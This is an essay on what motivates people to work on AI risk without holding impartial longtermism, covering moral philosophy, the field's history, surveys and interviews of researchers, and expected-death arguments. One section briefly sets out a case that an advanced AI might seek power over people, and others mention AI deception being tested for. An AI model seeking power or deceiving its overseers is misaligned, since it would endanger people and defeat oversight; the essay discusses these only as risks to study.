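# Motives for Working on AI Risk Without Impartial Longtermism

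## Longtermism, AI risk and what counts as a motive

AI safety work is research, policy, advocacy or support work that aims to lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. People do it in companies, universities, governments and non-profit organisations, some of them without pay. Many of the writers who first argued for it, and many of the donors who first funded it, were longtermists, who held that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many other people do not hold that view. Some have never thought about people in the far future, and others have concluded that those people matter little compared with people alive now. Whether anything else can bring such people into the work and keep them there is partly an ethical question and partly a psychological one, and the two are easy to confuse.

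### The moral views

Longtermism as just defined is a fairly modest view, since a person can have several key priorities at once. An official who spends extra to bury nuclear waste deeply for the sake of people ten thousand years from now reasons as a longtermist, but she may care just as much about this year's hospital budget.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future (from roughly a century after the decision) matter most in our choices. More precisely, they argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits then than in the near future. A strong longtermist giving away money would therefore ask first how each gift would affect people centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill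 also apply the thesis to career choice, so it bears on anyone deciding whether to work on AI.

Their argument compares saving lives now with preventing extinction. Their benchmark for doing good in the near future is malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life. The estimates they tabulate of how many people are still to come range from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth for ten thousand centuries with ten billion lives in each, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. If the smallest estimate is right and extinction would prevent all of those lives, $100 spent on preventing extinction matches $100 spent on nets when it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.025 ÷ 10¹⁴, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The required reduction is so small because the calculation includes people who do not exist yet and counts each of them in full.

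Impartial concern means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, whatever their relation to oneself and whenever they live. An impartial donor who could save one life would have no preference between a neighbour, a stranger abroad and a stranger living three centuries from now. Partial concern means giving extra weight to oneself, one's family, one's community or whatever else one is attached to. A father who goes into AI policy so that his daughters will live to grow old is acting from partial concern. Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, defines partiality a little more narrowly, as special concern for ourselves and for people with whom we have a special personal relationship. This would seem to exclude attachment to a country or to humanity as such.

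Hardly anyone is simply partial or simply impartial. Bernard Gert, whose analysis appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a person is impartial only with regard to some group and in some respect. Roughly, this means it makes no difference to her conduct which members of the group benefit or suffer harm. A judge may treat all litigants alike and still leave her whole estate to her son. Someone who rejects impartial longtermism may therefore still weigh people equally but limit the group to those now alive. A person with this present-centred concern would pay as much to save a child in Lagos as a child in Leeds, and next to nothing to ensure that there are any children in the year 2500. Alternatively, she may reject the equal weighing itself.

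Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and how well off, might also lead a person to something close to present-centred concern. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, so failing to create happy people is no loss. A couple who decide against having a child, for example, have not deprived that child of anything. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, lists such views as alternatives to the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who began writing on the subject in 1967, recalls that his main point was that utilitarianism requires us to make people happy, but not to create happy people.

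Future people can still matter on a person-affecting view. Someone who will be born in 2100 whatever we do can be worse off because of our choices, and a person who holds this view can object on their behalf. But large policies also change who is born, as Derek Parfit emphasized, and then it is hard to identify anyone for whom the worse policy was worse. Greaves and MacAskill argue that strong longtermism holds under several different assumptions about population ethics, and they discuss ways of affecting the far future other than preventing extinction. If they are right, a person-affecting view may not be enough on its own to avoid their conclusion.

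An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The risk of an AI-backed dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow would qualify, even if nobody died. A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity, whether or not civilisation later recovers. An example would be a pandemic that killed two billion people, after which the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. An impartial longtermist would consider extinction far worse than that pandemic, while someone who counts only deaths among people now alive would consider the pandemic about a quarter as bad as extinction.

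### How AI risk became a longtermist cause

A person can fear dangerous AI without holding any view about the far future. The two concerns became linked through particular people and institutions. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to two organisations with close ties to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes the prospect of technology remaking human beings. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but its staff changed course in 2005 because they had come to think that a superintelligence might kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and, after more than a decade of exchanges with Yudkowsky's circle, published *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the worry much more widely known. Bostrom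 had already argued in 2003, as Greaves and MacAskill recount, that total utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. For people who reasoned this way, extinction by AI meant the loss of all future lives as well as the deaths of everyone living. Their view had no name until about 2017, when MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, coined the word "longtermism".

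Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, took its name in 2011. Its early members gave much of their attention to poverty and favoured remedies such as malaria nets and deworming pills. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, describe how the movement's organisations rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Including future lives in the estimate of importance changes the ranking. A fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute told them that malaria and deworming then came out as lower-impact choices, and hoped that this was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Peter Singer, a philosopher closely associated with the movement, had reservations about ranking extinction risk above poverty.

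The donors needed some persuading, though apparently not about the moral argument. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute even though he agreed with many of its more controversial views. He explained that he knew little about AI research and saw few people with that knowledge endorsing the institute. By 2015 Open Philanthropy, the foundation he went on to lead, had reversed its position on both the institute and the cause. According to Taillandier and colleagues, Bostrom's book and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had led Karnofsky to conclude that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he had no better-qualified experts to defer to.

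Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has granted a further $205 million or more since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Transformer also reports that a tight circle of donors aligned with effective altruism funds training programmes such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors.

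*Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies the community that grew up in this way. It examines the community's epistemic culture, roughly its shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe, at four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), its findings include close-knit networks, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a danger of monoculture. In an Overthink interview, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said recruits came largely from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and read the same few books: *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*. Such a recruit could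 get the moral premise, the forecast, the research problem and the job lead from much the same people.

This picture is not a reliable guide to individual motives. Ahmed is a critic who regards the fear of extinction as speculative. Her group began its search for people in AI safety with the FTX Future Fund, the foundation of the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, so it was likely to find effective altruists. People can also learn the jargon, read the books and take the fellowship for reasons of their own. The group describes practitioners as people interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", a phrase quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). This description conflates how bad an event is with how far off it is, though a catastrophe could be only five years away.

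Work on AI risk has become less closely associated with longtermism since 2022, when several writers argued that the case for the work does not depend on it. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention future generations.

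### Three questions

Suppose that a programmer, Ines, reads Greaves and MacAskill at 24, looks for a mistake in their argument and finds none. She agrees that lowering the risk of extinction is the best thing she could do with her career, but she keeps her job at a firm that makes accounting software. Three years later, a friend shows her a puzzle about how a neural network stores what it has learned. She keeps thinking about it, and she takes a post on a safety team. By then she has read some replies to Greaves and MacAskill and no longer thinks it a loss if future people never come to exist. She stays on the team for six years, thinking that safety work does some good but suspecting that malaria research would do more.

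People who argue about motives for AI safety often ask one question where Ines's case needs three. The first, about justification, is whether there is good reason to do this work, and Ines answers yes throughout. The second, about priority, is whether there is reason to do it rather than other good work, and her answer changes from yes to no. The third, about motivation, is what in fact gets her to start and to continue. Nothing does at 24, but a puzzle does at 27. We settle the first two questions by argument, so far as we can settle them at all. The third is a question of fact about a person, and we answer it by watching what she does and asking her.

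Strong longtermism is mainly about priority. Greaves and MacAskill make only comparative claims, and they deny that the benefits available in the near future are small in absolute terms. Someone can therefore reject their thesis without rejecting the justification for safety work. She can also accept its axiological version, which is about the value of our options, without accepting that she must act on it. Greaves and MacAskill argue separately for a deontic version, which is about what we ought to do. Many moral philosophers would deny that the first version implies the second, because they think people are permitted not to do what would be impartially best. Lange discusses such permissions under the name of agent-centred options. Even a person who concedes that she ought to change career may not do it. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something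 without feeling some inclination to do it, but even if they are right, the inclination may be far too weak to make her resign.

Taillandier and colleagues report two remarks that fit the distinction fairly well. A graduate student in computer science had resisted the arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew of machine learning. Thinking about population ethics changed his mind, and he reconsidered his career. In his case a justification seems to have become a motive. A computer science professor said that a better person might spend more time on the subject, but that if he did, he would lose his funding and could not support as many students. He partly accepts the justification, but concern for his own students, among other things, discourages him from acting on it. Two remarks are limited evidence. Most of the interviews date from 2016 to 2021, when the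 professor could still describe the topic as fringe, and people always reconstruct what convinced them when they are asked about it later.

A motive is anything that helps lead a person to start working on AI risk or to continue. There are four to consider besides longtermism. A researcher may have present-centred concern, and want to prevent the deaths of the eight billion or so people now alive. She may have partial concern, and fear for herself, her children or something else she loves. She may have intrinsic motivation, and do the research because she finds it interesting or satisfying. Or she may have an instrumental motive, and do the work for benefits such as pay, standing or career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that widen a person's later options. Unlike the two kinds of concern, intrinsic and instrumental motives require no belief about catastrophe.

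Most people have several of these motives at once, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Asking whether someone would stay if one motive were removed can miss motives that matter. Suppose that Ines in her fourth year is still absorbed in her puzzle, earns twice what the accounting firm paid her, and has a baby whose future she worries about. If any one of these motives were removed, the others would keep her there, so the test would find that none of them makes a difference, even though she stays because of them. A motive may also affect which problems she picks, whether she publishes, and what sort of offer would tempt her away, even if it has no effect on whether she stays.

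## What people in the field say about their motives

Ines is an invented case. Finding out how many real people resemble her would require asking a large and varied sample of people in AI safety why they took up the work and why they still do it. Nobody appears to have published such a survey as of 2026. Most of the published studies cover related topics. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them when human-level AI might arrive, how it could cause a catastrophe, what would prevent one and what mistakes the field had made. The standard questions did not include why the experts had entered the field. Other surveys cover which arguments persuade AI experts, but what changes people's opinions may not be what gets them to change jobs. The evidence on motives therefore comes largely from studies with another purpose and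 from people who have volunteered their own accounts.

### The AE Studio surveys

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that also does research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), invited alignment researchers and effective altruists to fill in two online questionnaires. It found nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, the websites where the two communities discuss their work, and promised $40 to charity for each eligible participant. About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists replied. Both groups completed standard scales of personality and moral values. They also rated statements about their field, once to give their own opinion and once to guess their community's.

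About 25% of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. But they guessed that more than 40% of the community agreed. Most rated work on AI risk as somewhat promising, behind global health and animal welfare, but they expected the community to rate it very promising. A newcomer who learned about the movement from these people would have thought them more longtermist than they were, and might have kept her own doubts to herself.

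The 25% comes from a questionnaire, including the statements about longtermism, that AE Studio meant for effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work, so it should not be treated as a figure about people who work on AI safety. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) give no corresponding figure for alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. AE Studio did find that alignment researchers have very low discount rates, and remarked that this makes sense for longtermists. However, it measured discounting by asking people to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, and someone can be very patient about their own money without caring about people born after 2100.

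The results on moral values are a little more helpful. Alignment researchers scored lower than effective altruists on compassion and higher on liberty, which measures support for individual freedom and resistance to government control. We might expect this gap in compassion if many of them had entered the field for the puzzles or the pay. But alignment researchers still scored high on compassion, and AE Studio was comparing them with members of a movement for helping others. The alignment sample was also 84% male, compared with 60% of the effective altruists, and men tend to score lower than women on scales of this kind. The gap could exist even if both groups had the same motives.

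Berg and colleagues come closest to a claim about motives when they discuss personality. Alignment researchers scored well above the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions strongly, and they suggest that this may be part of what draws people to AI safety. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Even if it is true, it would not show whether these people's concern is impartial, because an anxious person could be afraid for humanity, for her children or for herself.

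Respondents also rated how promising they found different research directions. They ranked evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) highest, followed by methods for correcting present-day models, such as training them not to deceive, then plans to have AI itself solve the alignment problem, and lastly theoretical work. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because progress in them is more direct, tangible, measurable and prestigious. If so, people choose problems partly for satisfaction and status, even when something else brought them to the field. But a researcher who cared only about preventing deaths might give the same ranking, because these methods can be tried on existing models. AE Studio also has a stake in the matter because it favours neglected approaches, most of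 which it says would fall into the unpopular theoretical category.

How far these results apply to alignment researchers in general depends on who answered the survey. One reader, who had started the questionnaire and given up, guessed that the respondents were mainly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work, that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and that some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known organisations. The reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because AE Studio had encouraged anyone associated with alignment to take part. One respondent, who was unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher, heard of the survey through AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers that was short of money. They reported filling it in largely so that the Camp would get the $40. The Camp received $1,480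 of the $3,720 that alignment respondents directed to charity, about 40%. The same respondent found in the data that roughly 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with roughly 75% of those who had not. A more senior sample would therefore have given a noticeably different answer on that question, at least.

### The reply from the EA Survey

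AE Studio's result on longtermism surprised the researchers who run the EA Survey, a much larger poll of effective altruists. They objected that in their own data, the people most involved in the movement most favour longtermist causes. AI risk and biosecurity got the strongest support among the more than 500 respondents who worked for organisations in the movement and the more than 800 who worked directly on its causes. In one wave of the survey, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest priority only to a longtermist cause, and 13% only to a near-term one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. In 2024, highly engaged respondents would have given 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% for everyone else. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a digest of the 2024 results,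 engagement is by far the strongest predictor of priorities.

AE Studio answered that its respondents were also highly engaged, and that the two surveys had asked different questions. The EA Survey asked how much priority or money each cause should get, which encourages people to trade causes off against each other, while AE Studio's respondents could call every cause very promising. The wording may well explain part of the disagreement, and the sample probably explains another part. AE Studio let eligible respondents choose where to donate $40. Of the 164 donations it made for effective altruists, 81 went to animal charities and only 17 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety research among other things. Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey would have given animal causes about 24% of resources. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that AE Studio reached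 an unusually large number of people whose main concern is animals. Its measure of engagement was also crude. It counted people as actively involved if they spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes, and a reader who volunteered and gave away all income above a cap complained of not qualifying.

Both surveys have a more basic limitation as evidence about motives, because people's views on longtermist causes don't show whether their reasons are longtermist. Someone who accepts longtermism may still disagree that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, because she thinks it shouldn't have one. Someone who gives no weight to future people may put AI first because she expects it to kill her. The EA Survey's researchers use "longtermist" as shorthand for a group of causes, and they note that people may favour those causes for other reasons, such as their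 attitude to uncertain evidence.

They also offer some evidence that the shorthand is apt. In 2024, respondents who rated AI safety highly gave nearly twice as large a share of resources to the longtermist category as other respondents did. But the category's full name was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone worried only about people alive today would also have put AI there, which weakens this evidence. Better evidence comes from a statement close to strong longtermism, that nothing matters more in deciding how to do good than how our actions affect the very distant future. Respondents who agreed with it were considerably more likely to give AI safety a high priority. In the 2020 wave, 68.5% of respondents accepted an explicit statement of longtermism and 17.7% rejected it.

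Among effective altruists, longtermism and concern about AI seem to be correlated, but this does not show that people who hold both would lose interest in AI if they gave up longtermism. The EA Survey also omits safety workers with no connection to the movement, who are the most likely to have entered the field for other reasons.

### What people credit for their careers

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has twice asked people how they came to do the work it funds. Its invitation-only survey of autumn 2020 had up to 217 respondents. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the foundation mostly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good, and that most of them were involved in longtermist work or interested in it. Because respondents were more or less selected for longtermism, their answers cannot show how common it is.

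Rose asked longtermists what they remembered as having increased their expected impact on the world. On a measure based on the few largest influences on each person, organisations got about 40% of the credit, conversations and other direct dealings with particular people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and groups and discussion platforms 10%. Some individuals scored as high as whole organisations by giving advice or making introductions. But what increased people's impact can differ from what motivated them. For example, a woman who learned from her mother to care about strangers, and from a careers adviser which jobs to apply for, might reasonably credit the adviser.

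The 2023 survey was more open-ended. In one part, respondents listed, without prompts, the four most important influences on their current career. The respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which argues that more people should run the programmes, courses and events that bring others into the field.

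| Influence listed among the top four | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" | 22 | 7% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone (12 of these for LessWrong, which it runs) | 15 | 5% |
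| Peter Singer's writing; Open Philanthropy | 14 each | 4% each |
| Nick Bostrom's writing; Toby Ord's writing | 12 each | 4% each |
| Effective Altruism Forum | 11 | 3% |
| Redwood Research (7 of these for its training courses); Future of Humanity Institute; Scott Alexander's writing | 9 each | 3% each |
| FTX's philanthropic fund; ESPR (a summer camp); Global Challenges Project | 7 each | 2% each |
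| Centre for Effective Altruism; MATS; Atlas Fellowship | 6 each | 2% each |
| Online AGI Safety Fundamentals course; Cold Takes (Holden Karnofsky's blog); Global Priorities Institute; Rethink Priorities | 5 each | 2% each |

60% of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaker's team was funding. That figure is probably too high, because the team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through the programmes it wanted to assess, and people who knew which foundation was asking may have had its grantees in mind. The grantmaker acknowledges both problems. The answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022. The grantmaker thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023 than do now, when newcomers often encounter AI safety directly. The share of people who arrive without longtermism may have risen since then, but this survey cannot confirm it.

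The philosophical case for longtermism is less prominent in the table than one might expect. At most 41 people, or 12%, named the writing of MacAskill, Bostrom or Ord, and some of them may have meant MacAskill's earlier work on effective giving. However, longtermist arguments could have reached many more respondents through a university group. One student might get an argument from such a group, another most of her friends and a third a summer job, and all three would write "university group". The question is therefore much better at showing how people came into contact with the field than what made them care about it.

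Some answers were more personal. The foundation gives "inherent curiosity" and "my partner" as examples, without saying how many people gave them. Curiosity sounds like intrinsic motivation. A partner is harder to classify, since they may be someone the respondent wants to protect or may just have introduced the respondent to AI risk, for example by lending them *Superintelligence*. The way the foundation counted answers may also have hidden personal motives. No influence in its table has fewer than five mentions, and five parents could describe fear for their children in five different ways, which would be harder to count together than five mentions of the same organisation.

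### Individual accounts

The same grantmaker asked a number of people who seemed to be doing valuable work how they had got there. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research joined a reading group at Harvard, thought its members were "extremely cool" and made most of his close friends there. He says he probably wouldn't have considered working on the problem without being around clever people who took it seriously. Gabriel Wu, who does alignment research at OpenAI, recalls that students in the same circle believed in him and reminded him to apply for things. Marius Hobbhahn was given *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, in 2015, but worried for years about whether a career in AI safety was financially responsible. A personal grant removed that worry, and he went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind mentions, among many other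 things, finding a kind of research that suited him.

These accounts are anecdotes that the grantmaker chose, and an AI model summarised most of them. Still, Kaufman and Wu describe a motive that surveys of moral opinion miss, which is belonging to a group and being taken seriously by it. Belonging could count as partial concern if the person comes to care about the group for its own sake, or as an instrumental motive if she mainly wants its approval. It may be impossible to tell which applies to a newcomer. In either case, she could have joined the group without agreeing with its members about future generations, unless they required agreement.

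In *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2023, Sanjay (2023) asked for examples of people who reject longtermism and put a high probability on an AI catastrophe. Sanjay reasoned that whether unborn people count is an ethical question, independent of the factual question of whether AI will kill everyone, so objections to longtermism should be as common among people who expect catastrophe as among people who do not.

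Several replies gave reasons to expect a correlation anyway. One was that the same sort of person takes both abstract arguments seriously. Another was that a high risk of extinction is itself a reason to accept longtermism. People often doubt longtermism because they think nobody can predictably affect the distant future, but preventing an extinction that is likely to happen soon would do that. If this is right, some people will have become longtermists because they were worried about AI. The association in the EA Survey would then be partly due to concern about AI leading people to longtermism, when the reverse is usually assumed.

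Only one reply to Sanjay described a case in any detail, and it came from someone who had decided against the work. This person put the chance of extinction from AI in the next 30 years at between 1% and 5%, had the technical skills for safety research, and sympathised with person-affecting views. They estimated that lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, because eight billion people are alive, but they expected to do more good than that in other ways. This is rather surprising, since saving 8,000 lives would cost about $32 million at the price Greaves and MacAskill give for malaria nets. They also thought that most technical safety work speeds up AI and might bring extinction closer. They wanted to serve the poor in particular, and would have regarded a career spent on something that turned out to be useless as a wasted life. A strong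 longtermist could share the worry about speeding up AI. The other two objections concern the kind of life this person wanted to lead, which an estimate of lives saved does not address.

Nobody who replied on the effective altruism forum said they worked on AI safety out of concern for people now alive. One person knew some people who feared AI and were not longtermists, mostly because they were very unsure what work on AI would help. The lack of such replies is weak evidence, because a forum for effective altruists is a poor place to look for people who do safety work for ordinary reasons. For example, a government engineer who tests AI models because she does not want them to help anyone build a bomb may never have heard of longtermism.

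Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, has asked people in AI directly about their motives. In an interview recorded in June 2026, she told 80,000 Hours that she had been having hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies, some of them friends and some strangers. Nearly all expected large job losses within a few years. She said it was not uncommon for researchers at these companies to believe that AI has something like a 10% chance of killing everybody. She would probably not build such a thing herself, so she asked them why they did.

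The more common answer was that AI, if it goes well, will cure diseases and make everyone rich. Many people also believed that somebody was bound to build it, and some concluded that they could at least help make it safer and might as well get a financial stake in the result. Sun has talked to many young workers who sought jobs at AI companies because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" of people with no wealth and no work that anyone needs. She describes a widespread belief that people without a financial stake in AI, and their children, will be in serious trouble.

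Sun studied people who build frontier AI, so her interviews are only indirect evidence about people who try to make it safe. Still, they show that the motives a non-longtermist might bring to safety work can also lead people to build the technology. One researcher building it wanted to cure the diseases of people now alive, which is a present-centred concern, and another wanted shares for their children's sake, which is a partial one. One of the few remarks Sun reports about the distant future came from an influential man who said he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun believes such views are rare in the companies.

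Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether some of this was just posturing. Sun agreed that talk of a permanent underclass is often a joke, but she takes it seriously because it affects where people work. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half the friend's cohort had decided to finish early and go to AI companies. This account is secondhand and covers a single cohort, and the salaries alone might explain the decisions. Sun doubts that an ordinary liking for money explains how many people have moved, but her interviews can't measure what else might be involved.

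### The limits of self-report

People tend to give answers that make a good impression, and in AI safety those answers depend on the audience. A researcher may worry about losing her next grant if she tells a foundation concerned with global catastrophe that she likes the salary. Among technology investors, she might make a better impression by mentioning the salary and leaving out extinction. Sun reports that "doomer", a word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, has become the lowest-status label in those circles, though less so inside the AI companies. We therefore can't assume that self-reports always exaggerate altruism. AE Studio's questionnaires were anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to impress others, but people also like to think well of themselves, and this can distort even anonymous answers.

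Even a candid person may not know her own motives. Someone who has spent five years in AI safety has heard its main arguments so often that she can recite them more easily than she can recall her state of mind at 20. It is also hard to separate the influence of arguments from that of friends. Kaufman made close friends in the reading group during the same period that he became convinced, as language models improved, that the problem was urgent. When he says the group was probably necessary, he is estimating what would have happened if he had heard the same arguments in less appealing company, and we have no particular reason to think him better at such estimates than anyone else. Researchers could reduce this problem by questioning people when they first apply to a programme and again some years later, which would at least show whether their accounts change.

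The way these surveys recruited people probably also exaggerates how much longtermism matters in the field as a whole. AE Studio recruited through forums, and Open Philanthropy through acquaintances and the programmes it funds, and both methods favour people with ties to effective altruism. They also miss most of those who left. Rose describes the 2020 data as primarily about success stories, with little on people who started towards longtermist work and then turned away. If people drawn by intellectual interest usually left within two years, while those drawn by moral concern usually stayed for ten, a survey of current staff would find mostly the morally concerned and might wrongly suggest that interest hardly ever brings anyone in. Sampling from the past and present staff lists of companies, government institutes and non-profits would avoid much of this bias, but would require employers'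 cooperation.

Better sampling would not help if the questions were about the wrong thing. At 24, Ines was working on accounting software, though she would have agreed with every statement of longtermism in the EA Survey. It would be more useful to ask respondents about decisions in which their motives conflicted, such as turning down a more interesting project because a duller one seemed more likely to prevent a catastrophe, or staying in a safety job when a company offered far more money for other work. People can misremember or embellish those decisions too, but researchers can sometimes check their accounts with colleagues or against payslips.

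## The case for the work from the lives of people now alive

An AI catastrophe could kill the eight billion people now alive. Since 2022, several writers have argued that preventing those deaths would justify a great deal of work, even without counting future generations.

Neel Nanda made the argument in a 2022 blog post, shortly after he joined Anthropic. He described himself as highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views. He gave people now alive somewhat more weight than people in the near future, and much more than people in the distant future. He thought he should work full-time on AI safety, and that these disagreements with longtermists made no important difference to that conclusion. Nanda is therefore the sort of person Sanjay asked about a year later. But his post is weaker evidence that the argument motivates him, because he remarked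 that people can accept it and still be unable to motivate themselves with it. He said he found it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and from being around people who respect the work.

### A 1% chance of extinction

Nanda was giving advice on how to introduce newcomers to effective altruism, so he looked for the weakest claim that would be enough to make the case. For AI, he settled on a probability of at least 1% that it causes human extinction within his lifetime, though his own estimate was 10–20%. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million deaths in expectation, more than five times the 15 million he attributed to Covid. He thought people could find this alarming without being maximisers of expected value. Hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing, whether or not they had ever calculated an expected value. It is hard to think of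 a plausible moral view on which a 1% chance that everyone dies would be unimportant.

Nanda's case for the 1% begins with the human brain. Evolution produced general intelligence even though brains use a lot of energy and have to fit through the birth canal, so engineers can probably produce it too. They also have no obvious reason to stop at the human level. Gorillas now survive largely because humans want them to, and people might come to depend on AI systems in the same way. Specifying the right objective for such a system is also notoriously hard. If the system has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands what it could do with power over people, it may have an incentive to seek that power. Nanda thought it "by no means obvious" that this argument holds, but he only needed it to be plausible enough for a probability of 1%.

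Nanda also pointed out that extinction is a very demanding standard, since it requires the deaths of everyone, including Australian farmers and submarine crews. He cared less than a longtermist would about whether a few survivors could rebuild, so he could also count disasters that killed nearly everyone, which makes it easier to reach 1%.

One commenter objected that people need a good plan for reducing the risk as well as an important problem. Many in the field doubt that most work called safety research reduces the risk, and some think careless work increases it. Nanda conceded the point about tractability. The 1% measures the size of the problem, but someone deciding whether to work on it also needs some idea of how much of that 1% anyone can remove.

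### The price of a one-in-a-million chance

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among effective altruists, tried to find a choice on which a longtermist and a thoughtful "short-termist" would disagree. In his example, we can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. The short-termist is indifferent, while the longtermist prefers to prevent the war because of all the people who would otherwise never be born. Alexander admitted that he had rigged the example, and nobody can ever be certain of lifting a billion people out of poverty.

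Alexander's more realistic comparison uses the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's recommended charities. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth about 7,000 present lives, which those charities could save for roughly $30 million. A donor who cares only about people now alive should therefore prefer to spend $30 million on preventing extinction if it lowers the probability by more than one in a million. Alexander thought it could probably do much better than that. But he also thought that nobody can reliably calculate numbers so small, so it is hard to be confident that any particular grant would lower the probability enough.

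On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population, $100 spent on safety work had to reduce the probability by only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ to match malaria nets. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the required reduction is 0.025 ÷ (8 × 10⁹), or about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is 12,500 times as large. Leaving out future people changes the decision only if the reduction that $100 achieves lies between these two figures.

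### Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the risk

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give the most detailed version of the argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They ask what the United States government should do if it applies the tests it uses for road safety and air pollution to global catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

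Their probabilities come from Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe. They then assume that the risk is the same in every decade, which makes it 1.85% per decade, because 0.9815¹⁰ is about 0.83.

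The calculation of one person's risk assumes that everyone is equally likely to die in a catastrophe. The world population should stay below nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed five billion people would kill at least five ninths of the population. Five ninths of the 1.85% risk of such a catastrophe is 1.03%. About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which lowers the figure to about 1%. On these assumptions, an American is roughly ten times as likely to die in such a catastrophe within ten years as in a car accident.

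Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their assumption of constant risk is doubtful. The most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, although the world may be better prepared by then. Shulman and Thornley also treat the whole of Ord's 10% estimate for AI as a risk of five billion deaths. But Ord was estimating existential risk, which includes outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship that might kill relatively few people. On the other hand, his figure leaves out an AI disaster that killed six billion people if the survivors recovered. It is not obvious which error is larger.

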